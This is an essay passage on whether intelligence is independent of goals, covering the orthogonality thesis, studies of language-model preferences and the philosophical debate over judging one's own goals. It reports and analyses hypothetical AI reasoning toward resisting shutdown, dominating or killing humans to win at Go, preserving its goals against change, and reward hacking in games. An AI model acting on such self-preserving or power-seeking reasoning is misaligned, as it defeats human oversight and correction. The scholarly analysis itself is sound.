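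OpenAI had already argued that memory made a large difference. In July, it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness at that time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record got too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the later tests by ARC Prize show an effect in the same direction.

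How we describe the gap depends on where we draw the boundary around the agent. If the agent is only the trained model, the harness is part of the environment, and Astra is one agent that does better in one environment than in another. If the agent is the model plus its harness, there are two agents, and one has a much better memory. Software that deletes part of the history before the model chooses an action changes the combined system's policy. Legg and Hutter's table learner likewise became a more capable agent when its table covered two rounds instead of one.

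Both boundaries are useful, and ARC Prize now reports a score for each. It treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, because they all get the same minimal interface. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Someone who wants to know what Astra can achieve in use should look mainly at the Provider Adapter score, since people normally use such a model with software that manages its memory.

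With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The human players had no notepad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. In that respect, the Provider Adapter makes Astra's situation closer to theirs than the Standard harness does. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

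In another test, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together. But Astra wrote the programs itself during the game, so it seems to deserve some credit for them.

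## Does the definition make intelligence independent of goals?

An agent shows practical intelligence by pursuing its goal well, whatever the goal is. This definition doesn't establish Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is roughly that an agent with any goal could be highly intelligent. It also doesn't establish that anyone could build such agents or that training would tend to produce them.

### Three versions of the thesis

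Bostrom writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He means that nearly every combination of intelligence level and final goal is logically possible, including a brilliant agent that wants only to calculate more digits of pi. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

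Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He considers only high intelligence because one can always make an agent stupider. He argues first that such agents can exist in theory and then that people could build them, though he says his arguments make the second claim more likely but don't prove it.

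*Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, for every goal that can feasibly be pursued, there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, this agent needn't be more complicated or less efficient than other agents. For example, if aliens could get us to pursue a goal by paying us, an agent that wanted that goal for its own sake could pursue it at least as well.

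| Version | Claim about almost any final goal | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | It could in principle go with almost any level of intelligence | A contradiction between high intelligence and a large class of goals |
| Armstrong | A highly intelligent agent with this goal can exist | A large class of simple goals that no highly intelligent agent could have |
| Arbital's strong form | An agent with this goal can pursue it as well as an agent working for pay | A goal that agents working for pay can pursue better than any agent that has it |

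*The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay that criticises the strong form, restates it in terms of program length. An agent's program should be about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a description of its goal. If the intelligence takes a million bits and the goal of making paperclips takes 500, the agent should take about 1,000,500 bits. If the agent also needed 100,000 bits of machinery to stop it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, the strong form would be false.

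### The argument from a swappable goal

The usual argument for the thesis has three steps:

1. An agent is practically intelligent to the extent that it chooses actions likely to further its goal, whatever the goal is.
2. It is possible to build a planner that takes any utility function as an input and finds actions with high expected utility.
3. Swapping one utility function for another therefore changes the agent's goal and leaves its skill intact.

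A route planner for couriers could predict how many parcels each route would deliver and pick the route with the highest number. A saboteur who wanted parcels to go missing could make it pick the route with the lowest number instead, and its predictions would be as good as before.

The definition supplies only the first step. The second is a claim about what someone could build, and it assumes that the planner's skill doesn't depend on its goal. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end could play to lose if the sign of its scoring were reversed. But no program can search that far, so a practical one relies on rules of thumb about which positions are promising, such as those where the king is well protected. Many of these rules are wrong for a player who wants to lose, so a program switched to that goal would play badly until it had new ones. Similarly, people given Chollet's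 route puzzle are good at finding short routes and poor at finding long ones.

This shows that changing a goal can take more than changing one input. It doesn't refute the thesis, because a programmer could replace the rules of thumb as well.

The second step also assumes that the goal is tractable, meaning that an agent can feasibly work out which actions would further it. In an example from Arbital, aliens pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty estimating how many paperclips a plan would produce or looking for a plan that produces more. We would also remember to eat, since we couldn't keep making paperclips if we starved. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions and get the same answers.

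Some goals fail this test. We couldn't make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much the aliens paid us. Armstrong thinks an agent can still have an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic, and would pursue it by looking for a contradiction in logic. That seems right while the agent is unsure whether it can succeed. Once it knows that no action has any chance of success, all its actions have the same expected utility, so it can't show skill by choosing among them.

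### From ideal agents to real ones

AIXI comes close to the planner in the second step, since it pursues whatever reward signal it receives, but no computer could run it. Even a computable version can only have goals about what it observes. Arbital notes that it would be hard to adapt this design to pursue the existence of large diamonds rather than a reward for making them. This limitation doesn't refute the thesis, which requires only that some design works for each goal.

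Researchers have also described agents that can accept any utility function, reason about themselves and keep their goal when they change their own program. According to Arbital, as of early 2017 these agents needed time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. If a statement of *n* symbols took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, for example, ten symbols would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A critic of the thesis could claim that practical versions will be possible for only some goals. According to Arbital, the research shows no sign of this.

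Armstrong tries to extend the thesis from ideal agents to real ones with a thought experiment. Suppose an agent with unlimited resources wants to design a machine that will achieve its goal in our world. It would design the most effective machine possible, and Armstrong concludes that this machine would be a highly intelligent agent with the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis for some goal has to claim that this designer would fail, and that a highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources.

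The thought experiment has two gaps. If the goal handicaps every agent with limited resources, even the most effective machine possible could perform poorly. The designer might also get better results from a machine with a different goal, just as an employer who wants a clean office hires cleaners who want wages. Armstrong shows how much a critic has to claim, but not that the claim is false.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a related criticism in comments on the Arbital article. He thinks the only robust argument for the thesis concerns agents with unlimited computing power and doesn't address efficiency. He suggests several ways a goal could make a real agent less efficient. For instance, a large agent might contain many internal processes, some of which tend to multiply at the expense of its overall goal. An agent that wanted human happiness would have to spend effort suppressing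 them, while one that wanted only to expand its own influence could let them compete. He also suggests that pursuing anything beyond an agent's own sense data may take extra resources.

Christiano doesn't expect a small loss of efficiency to matter much. In his simple model, two projects compete to develop the most powerful AI, and luck often makes one twice as productive as the other. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. So even if the strong form is false, agents with the favoured goals could lack a decisive advantage. A goal that made agents far less efficient would matter more, and he warns that a sloppy argument can make one approach to AI look a tenth as effective as another when it is really a millionth as effective.

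### Is the thesis true by definition?

Defining intelligence as skill at pursuing any goal doesn't make the thesis true by definition, so the thesis isn't empty. The definition guarantees that no goal counts as stupid in itself, but some fact about how minds work could still prevent agents with certain goals from being intelligent. Similarly, we measure how fast people run without taking their weight into account, but the way bodies work prevents anyone who weighs 300 kg from running fast.

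Armstrong concedes that the thesis is trivially true of an AI built around an explicit utility function, because its programmers could replace the function. He thinks the interesting cases are neural networks, evolved programs and humans, none of which have a separate utility function to replace. He also thinks the thesis is worth defending because some philosophers and AI researchers deny it. They have argued that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, or that AI systems will drift towards particular moral systems.

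Arbital counts only the search for actions in the outside world as part of a goal's own difficulty, so the strong form of the thesis isn't true by definition. Suppose an agent could easily work out how to make paperclips but found it unusually hard to go on wanting them, or to build a successor that wanted them. This would be evidence against the thesis, and its defenders couldn't dismiss it by calling the goal intractable.

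One commenter on the article still suspects that defenders switch between a "true-but-useless" thesis and a useful but implausible one. Suppose an agent prefers sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple, and pineapple to sausage. Some defenders say that such circular preferences are not goals, so it doesn't matter if no powerful agent can have them. But if "goals" means only the goals that powerful agents can have, the thesis is empty. Defenders can avoid this by saying in advance which goals they mean, such as maximizing paperclips or human happiness, because a claim about agents with those goals could turn out to be false.

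Some arguments for the thesis are also too general. If a million bits describe a mind, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible minds, so one might expect at least one intelligent mind to have any given goal. But as Arbital acknowledges, this is an equally good argument that some highly intelligent mind believes 2 + 2 = 5. The argument about the aliens' payments doesn't have this problem, because an agent that gets simple sums wrong will make mistakes whatever it wants, whereas wanting paperclips needn't make an agent any worse at predicting or planning.

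Armstrong also notes that eminent scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, which suggests that high intelligence doesn't fix a person's ethics. But these are only a few examples, and they cover a narrow range because, as Bostrom points out, any two human brains are nearly identical compared with the variety of possible minds. Examples from people can therefore show that intelligence leaves some freedom in goals, but not that it leaves nearly complete freedom.

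### Exceptions

Bostrom's "more or less" allows for exceptions, and some are uncontroversial. A very simple agent can't have a very complex goal, because it has nowhere to store it. A bacterium can swim towards glucose, for example, but it couldn't store the goal of making a tax system fairer. Even a highly intelligent agent could have a goal that is too complex to use. Armstrong's examples are a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe and one that takes the agent twenty years to check. Bostrom adds that an agent might delete part of its own utility function if that part took a lot of resources to store and was unlikely to affect a decision.

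An agent that urgently wants to be stupid and can modify itself won't stay intelligent for long. It could start out intelligent, and might even need intelligence to find a good way of making itself stupid. Armstrong doubts that such an agent would have become intelligent in the first place. The same problem can arise indirectly if an agent wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient.

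Other goals refer to the agent's reasoning in subtler ways. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that, for any consistent set of rules that can express basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules can't prove. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the statement of this kind that a more intelligent version of itself couldn't prove. The statement changes each time the agent becomes more intelligent. Arbital excludes goals such as making paperclips for some reason other than valuing paperclips, because these specify how the agent must think as well as what it must achieve.

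Extreme impatience is a less clear exception. Suppose an agent can make one paperclip today, or spend today building a machine that will make 100 tomorrow. If it values tomorrow's paperclips at a thousandth of today's, those 100 are worth only a tenth of a paperclip today, so it makes the single paperclip. It will rarely gather resources or improve its own abilities, and it would score badly on a measure of intelligence based on convergent instrumental goals. But by the definition of practical intelligence, it could be a perfect planner, because it chose correctly given what it wants, even though it has little use for long plans. Extreme patience can also lower a score based on resources, if the agent spends them on unlikely ways of surviving the end of the universe.

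These exceptions mean the thesis can't be taken literally, but they don't affect goals like making paperclips. They also show that a combination of goal and intelligence may be possible at one moment but might not last. Armstrong's claim is only about which agents can exist, and doesn't say that an agent could keep its goal while its intelligence rose or fell.

### Could some goals make an agent more intelligent?

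If impatience can hold an agent back, another goal might help it. Imagine agents that all believe in Newtonian physics and want to arrange matter in various ways. Some of them want arrangements that are, unknown to them, working quantum computers. Pursuing this goal would give them computing power that the others don't know is possible. In a less contrived case, an agent that wants to build varied and interesting things might be more likely to discover quantum effects than one that wants to build the same object repeatedly.

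Arbital answers a similar worry, that a paperclip maker would do less science than an agent with real curiosity. If we can see that research would lead to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maker can see it too, and will do the research for that reason. This argument is convincing when the agent knows roughly what research is worth, but the Newtonian agents don't. Their beliefs rule out quantum computers, so those that aren't looking for unusual arrangements have no reason to expect a benefit from building them.

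How much this matters depends on what we count as intelligence. The lucky agents gain more resources, but they didn't choose better if we judge their choices by the information they had. However, extra computing power could soon make them better planners by that standard too. A goal can therefore affect how intelligent an agent becomes, even if it doesn't affect how well the agent reasons at the start.

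### Agents that don't divide neatly

*The Obliqueness Thesis* raises a more basic objection, that real agents may not divide into a part that holds their goals and a part that supplies their intelligence. The essay argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without leading all agents to the same ones. It rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, that goals converge as intelligence increases.

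Intelligence and preferences are connected, because more intelligent agents tend to have more consistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers pineapple pizza to sausage, plain to pineapple, and sausage to plain. If it starts with sausage and pays $1 for each trade to a slice it likes better, after three trades it has sausage again and is $3 poorer. Highly intelligent agents tend to avoid such losses. Less intelligent agents can't do so in a complicated world, because checking all their preferences against each other takes too much computation. But consistency restricts the form of an agent's preferences much more than their content, since an agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples can both be perfectly consistent.

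*The Obliqueness Thesis* argues that intelligence affects the content of an agent's goals because it changes how the agent describes the world, and nobody has a satisfactory way to translate old goals into new descriptions. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and thinks of them as bent pieces of wire. It then learns physics and finds that it can hold sheets of paper together with static electricity. It has to decide whether this counts as a paperclip, and its original goal may not contain an answer. People face similar questions when they learn that the atoms in their bodies are constantly being replaced and wonder what makes them the same person. The argument is weaker for goals that translate easily, such as keeping a particular number in a computer's memory high.

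The essay also argues that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Suppose that one commuter thinks the chance of rain is 1/3, while another thinks it is 1/2 but cares only half as much about everything that happens when it rains. For any action, let *w* be its cost in wet weather and *d* its cost in dry weather. The expected costs are:

*first commuter* = (1/3) × *w* + (2/3) × *d*

*second commuter* = (1/2) × (*w*/2) + (1/2) × *d* = (1/4) × *w* + (1/2) × *d*

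The second is always three quarters of the first, so the two commuters always make the same choice. The example shows only that an observer can't tell beliefs from values by looking at the commuters' choices. There could still be a sharp line between them, since one commuter could have a forecast stored in one part of the brain and a dislike of rain in another. If there is no sharp line, we might expect an agent's values to change as it becomes more intelligent, because its beliefs tend to change.

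*The Obliqueness Thesis* treats this argument as weaker than the one about consistency and supports it with logical induction, a method by which a computer with limited time assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. The method works like a betting market in which programs place bets and a theorem prover settles them. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, so the market can end up giving them different probabilities depending on how it started. These probabilities resemble values because no fact determines them, but they still change with further reasoning as the market makes them consistent with its other estimates. If an agent's values worked the same way, they would be neither fixed nor bound to converge.

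None of this shows that a highly intelligent paperclip maker is impossible. The essay mainly challenges the strong form, and allows that some combinations of intelligence and goals may be much more natural than others. It guesses that values and intelligence are nearly aligned, only "3 degrees off", but acknowledges that it is unclear what the number would measure. The computer scientist Wei Dai replies that this changes little in practice, because it still matters which agents people build as long as superintelligent agents can end up with different values and we would accept only some of them.

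### What training tends to produce

Even if highly intelligent agents with almost any goal are possible, most of them may never exist. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people concerned about AI risk for often defending the claim that hostile AI is possible and then arguing as if it were likely. The distinction matters because developers use particular training methods rather than picking agents at random from all the possible ones, and Armstrong expects them to aim at a narrow range of goals.

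Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a critic of the thesis has to show that an agent needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. Current training methods suggest that agents don't need particular goals, at least for narrow tasks. Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much of some reward as possible, and developers can make systems very good at collecting almost any reward that doesn't come too rarely. Some video game systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. If we treat the reward as the system's goal, then a system can become very skilled at pursuing a pointless goal.

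Dung leaves open whether this is also true of the ability to solve a broad range of complex problems in the real world. A system could learn to go round in circles from a single video game, but it wouldn't learn physics, law or negotiation there. If systems can learn such broad skills only from certain rewards, broad intelligence restricts the goals they are likely to have. Dung also notes that a system's goal is harder to identify when it learns in another way, such as by imitating examples.

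Large language models have the broadest skills of current AI systems, and they learn many of those skills by predicting text that people wrote. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they pick up human values the same way. A good answer usually has to be both correct and acceptable to the person who asked, so a model learns to select for both. The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. It argues that they wouldn't turn the world into paperclips, because they choose steps that seem plausible to people rather than whatever leads to the goal.

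This is a reason to expect certain values from a certain kind of training, but not to think that the skills depend on those values. A person can learn chess from a teacher who loves fair play and then use what they learned to cheat. To show that the skills do depend on the values, someone would have to find that training a model towards different values also made it less capable, or that models trained on very different values failed to become broadly capable.

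### Do preferences change with capability?

Several studies have examined whether language models' preferences are related to their capability. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. More capable models made more consistent choices. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences for 25% of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them for less than 1%.

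These models' choices also fitted expected utility better. When a model compared a guaranteed outcome with a gamble, the value it gave the gamble was closer to the average value of the possible results. This supports the claim that intelligence goes with consistent preferences, though it doesn't show that more capable models have any particular goal.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that as models became more capable, their rankings of outcomes became more alike. We would not expect this if intelligence and goals varied independently across these models. But the researchers suspect that the cause is overlap in the text used to train large models, in which case greater capability may not itself make the rankings converge. Retraining can also change the rankings. When the researchers trained a model on the simulated views of a citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in situations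 that weren't part of the training.

Larger models also placed less value on futures in which their preferences would be reversed. Bostrom predicts something similar for agents with final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps that goal. Mazeika and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

Critics object that the study required models to choose every time. It found that GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that this ranking of countries disappeared when the model could say it was indifferent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models neutral answers to questions about their values, and the models chose them between 48% and 100% of the time.

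Consistent choices don't prove that a preference is real. Suppose someone doesn't care which country a charity helps but, when made to choose between two, always picks the one that comes first in the alphabet. Their choices will be consistent and fit a utility function exactly. More capable models could be more consistent partly because they break ties more systematically.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so that their choices had consequences. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones again had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation was −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured whichever option appeared first or second. When the choice was between tasks from different occupations, the correlation without such models was only −0.25,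 which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because choices that depend on the order of the options are inconsistent too. That is reasonable for a measure of consistency, but the figures that exclude those models are better evidence about preferences between tasks.

Given a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models chose the shorter one more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to train models to avoid tedious work, since customers often want to delegate it.

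But the models agreed less about occupations than about questions, and they tended to agree most with others of similar capability. This could mean that certain preferences emerge as models become more capable, or that stronger models are trained differently. Wang and colleagues had no access to models trained only to predict text, so they couldn't tell which preferences came from the text and which from later training.

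It is also unclear whether such preferences are goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured how seven models ranked outcomes, and could then predict about 94% of the models' other choices. Next, they asked the models to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low if its text won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

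The models were able to improve their work, since urging them to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time. They also tended to write worse texts when winning would fund something clearly harmful, but their individual rankings had no detectable effect on quality.

An agent that had one of these outcomes as a final goal should work harder when doing so makes the outcome more likely. The preferences in these experiments may therefore be a poor guide to what more capable models would pursue. To answer Dung's question, researchers would need to train equally capable models with different rewards or on different text, then compare both what the models choose and what they work for.

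## Does intelligence include judging one's own goals?

An agent with practical intelligence is good at furthering a goal, but people also ask whether their goals are worth having. If intelligence includes asking this, and very intelligent agents tend to answer correctly, then such an agent would give up a goal like making as many paperclips as possible. The orthogonality thesis would then be false, or true only of a narrow kind of intelligence. Philosophers disagreed about whether reason can judge goals long before anyone asked the question about machines.

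### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Cleverness is the ability to achieve the goals we set ourselves. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but if the goal is bad it is "mere smartness". Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good goal, so a burglar who picks the one window that nobody watches is clever but not practically wise. Despite the similar names, practical intelligence in agent foundations is much closer to Aristotle's cleverness than to his practical wisdom.

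Aristotle makes a similar point about deliberation. A clever bad man will work out how to get what he wants. In one sense he has deliberated correctly, but he has got himself "a great evil". Aristotle therefore distinguishes deliberating well toward a particular end from deliberating well without qualification, which requires a good end. He adds that someone who reaches the right conclusion through a false step has not deliberated excellently, and neither has someone who takes a long time over something that another person works out quickly.

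Aristotle says that virtue makes us aim at the right target and practical wisdom makes us take the right means. The two depend on each other because wickedness deceives people about what is best, so a wicked person reasons from a false starting point. Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. On this view, making a bad man cleverer would not correct his goals, because he needs a better character to see that they are mistaken.

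### Can reason supply a goal?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, denies that a goal can be mistaken in this way. He argues that reasoning only discovers how ideas are related and what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know how much will pay a debt, and the arithmetic alone would not make him act. If we don't care about a cause or its effect, learning that one leads to the other can't move us. Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where the passions include desires as well as emotions.

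Hume thinks a passion can't be false, because unlike a belief it doesn't represent the world. In this respect, being angry is like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. He calls a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit they wrongly think tastes good, or when the person chooses means that won't achieve their end. If someone makes neither mistake, Hume thinks it is not contrary to reason for them to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to choose their own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort.

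People often feel that reason is holding back their desires. Hume thinks they are confusing reason with calm passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, which cause so little disturbance that they feel like reasoning. In Hume's view, when a father puts down a drink for the sake of his children, one desire he has overcomes another.

Expected utility theory resembles Hume's account, because an agent revises its probabilities in response to evidence but takes its utilities as given. But Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Vassend, who points out that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utility function while keeping its probabilities fixed. He finds it puzzling that the literature has neglected the possibility of updating utilities.

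In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant agrees with Hume about skill. He says that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are of equal worth in so far as each achieves its purpose. He also warns that intelligence and good judgement can do great harm in someone with a bad will, and that a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous.

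Kant denies that all practical reasoning is about how to achieve a given goal. Rules of skill are hypothetical imperatives, which apply to us only if we want a certain result, while a categorical imperative commands an action without reference to any further aim. Kant argues that ends we adopt because of our desires have only relative worth, so they can support only hypothetical imperatives. But he holds that a rational being exists as "an end in himself", so reason supplies an end that doesn't depend on anyone's desires. Kant thinks moral laws apply to every rational being, not just to humans, so on his view they would apply to a rational machine.

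This doesn't mean that the machine would obey them. In his 1793 book on religion, Kant says that even the most wicked person feels the force of the moral law, but makes obeying it conditional on self-love. According to Müller and Cannon, Kant thought that greater intelligence brings both better moral insight and stronger moral motivation. But Kant says that even the most ordinary mind can easily become very accurate about morality, which suggests that clever people have no great advantage. His account seems to rule out a rational agent that is completely indifferent to morality, but not a highly intelligent one that puts something else first.

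### The man who ignores Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that some basic preferences are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about any on a future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false belief about Tuesdays, and when a Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone would.

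Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational without lacking intelligence. His definition of intelligence covers only skills such as planning, and he states the orthogonality thesis in terms of intelligence because some philosophers use "rationality" to mean more than this. He takes no position on whether Parfit is right. He wants to predict what different systems would do, and a system that falls short of a philosopher's standard of rationality could still powerfully influence the world.

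The preference may leave the man worse off even by his own standards. Suppose he has an appointment for a slightly painful filling on Wednesday. On Monday he pays his dentist $10 to do it on Tuesday without an anaesthetic. When the drilling starts, he pays another $100 to stop and finish on Wednesday after all. He has lost $110 and gained nothing. But each choice was the best for what he wanted at the time. A good planner would foresee the problem on Monday and look for a dentist who doesn't allow changes. His strange preference makes planning harder, but he can still be very good at it, as Bostrom's reply requires.

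### Two meanings of "intelligence" in one argument

Müller and Cannon think that a well-known argument about AI goes wrong because it ignores this kind of distinction. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. An agent with any level of intelligence can have any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

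In 1965, I. J. Good gave the usual reason for the first premise. A machine that was better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design even better ones and leave human intelligence far behind.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains of interest. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which is about practical intelligence, or what they call "instrumental intelligence". An argument that changes the meaning of a word partway through is invalid. For example, "banks keep money safe" and "every river has two banks" don't imply that every river has two places that keep money safe.

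One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only part of a superintelligent agent's intelligence. They consider two ways to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" the same meaning throughout.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the orthogonality thesis implies that an agent could surpass humans at almost everything and still have any goal at all. Müller and Cannon object that humans can reflect on their goals, on moral grounds among others. Someone raised to care only about paperclips could come to think that this was a poor way to spend a life, so an agent that greatly surpasses humans should be able to do the same. A defender of the thesis would have to say that such an agent couldn't or wouldn't reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or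 would revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

The word "intelligence" could instead mean instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs, are far better than any human at finding winning moves in Go, but they are no danger to anyone. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. In scenarios where such a program becomes dangerous, it first calculates that it would win more often if it had more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and no one able to turn it off. To do this, it has to take into account things outside what Müller and Cannon call its "frame", the range of things it treats as relevant to the problem.

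Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep redefining her problem as the situation changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think an AI would need the general's kind of intelligence to escape human control. But they ask why an AI that can keep widening its view of what is relevant would stop before considering whether its own goal is worthwhile.

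The example of the general doesn't quite show that intelligence includes judging one's final goals. When the general gives up a battle, she abandons an instrumental goal because it no longer serves her final goal of winning the war. She could do this brilliantly in an unjust war without asking whether her side ought to win. An agent that can't judge its instrumental goals will plan badly, but it doesn't follow that a good planner has to judge its final goal too.

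### What could a Go machine think?

Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo that wants only to win at Go. According to the people who warn about AI, they say, such a machine could think that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it would have a better chance if it dominated the world or killed all humans. But it supposedly could not have any of these thoughts:

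- Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- I am responsible for what I do.
- Dominating the world would mean suppressing others, which may cause suffering and violate their rights.
- It is bad to kill all humans, other things being equal.
- It is better to keep a promise than to break it, other things being equal.
- Stabbing my opponent would hurt her, so I should avoid it, other things being equal.
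- Some things matter more than my winning at Go.
- It is better to have consistent goals than inconsistent ones.
- Some goals are better than others.
- It is better for overall utility to be as high as possible than as low as possible.

Müller and Cannon think the line between the two groups is arbitrary. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that it looks arbitrary only because their word "accessible" is ambiguous. Calling a thought accessible to a machine could mean that the machine can consider whether a claim is true, or that it can conclude that the claim is true. A superintelligent machine could consider every thought on the list, since humans can. But a more intelligent agent isn't always more likely to accept a claim. For example, it is less likely to conclude that the moon is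 made of green cheese.

Whether the machine accepts that killing all humans is bad then depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, because the number of wins is assumed to stay the same. If it means "breaks more of the Ten Commandments", the machine can accept the claim, but Häggström expects it to answer, in effect, that it cares about Go and not the Ten Commandments.

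His distinction also shows that the list mixes different kinds of claim. A good planner would have to predict that people suffer when someone suppresses them, if only because they might fight back. It would also have a practical reason to prefer consistent goals, since circular preferences can lead to needless losses. Stabbing someone hurts her whatever the machine wants, but that doesn't settle whether the machine should avoid it. Predictions, which help with any goal, therefore differ in principle from judgements of worth by a standard other than winning at Go. The machine can understand these judgements, but they give it no reason to change its plans unless something besides its goal can motivate it.

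### Judging a goal by that goal

Häggström believes that the argument for existential risk needs only instrumental intelligence, and he finds it hard to think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goal. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goal it had afterwards, because an AI's goal is just what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect. He disagrees with them about whether reflection would lead it to change its goal.

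Suppose an agent that makes paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and since its goal is still to make paperclips, it will compare them by how many paperclips it would make under each. If it expects to make a million by keeping its goal and 200 by switching, it will keep its goal.

This is true for a general reason. Let *a*(*G*) be the plan that does best by goal *G*, and *a*(*H*) the plan that does best by another goal *H*. Then

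*value of a*(*G*) *by goal G* ≥ *value of a*(*H*) *by goal G*,

because no plan does better by *G* than the one that does best by *G*. An agent that judges by its present goal therefore can't expect to gain by adopting a different one, as long as its goal affects the world only through its own actions.

The condition fails when others respond to the goal itself. Bostrom observes that an agent may lose good deals if its partners can't trust it, so it might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let them verify this. The hitchhiker in the desert would have got his ride this way. An agent may also have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become more compassionate.

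In a more extreme example from Häggström, an even more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and reads its code. It threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker changes its goal at once, because this leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that an agent following causal or evidential decision theory would give in, but one following functional decision theory seemingly would not. Supporters of functional decision theory designed it partly to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail.

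In these cases, adopting the new goal furthers the old one. Müller and Cannon instead expect a superintelligent agent to discover that its old goal wasn't worth having.

### People who change their final goals

People do sometimes seem to discover that their goals aren't worth pursuing. A banker who has worked for years to get rich may decide that money doesn't matter much and become a nurse. If human intelligence allows this, it may seem odd that greater intelligence wouldn't.

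Häggström suggests that people's flexibility is a sign of confusion rather than of greater intelligence. Humans don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try different ones until one suits them, and other people easily influence them. The paperclip maker has a clear final goal, and Häggström compares it to a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose.

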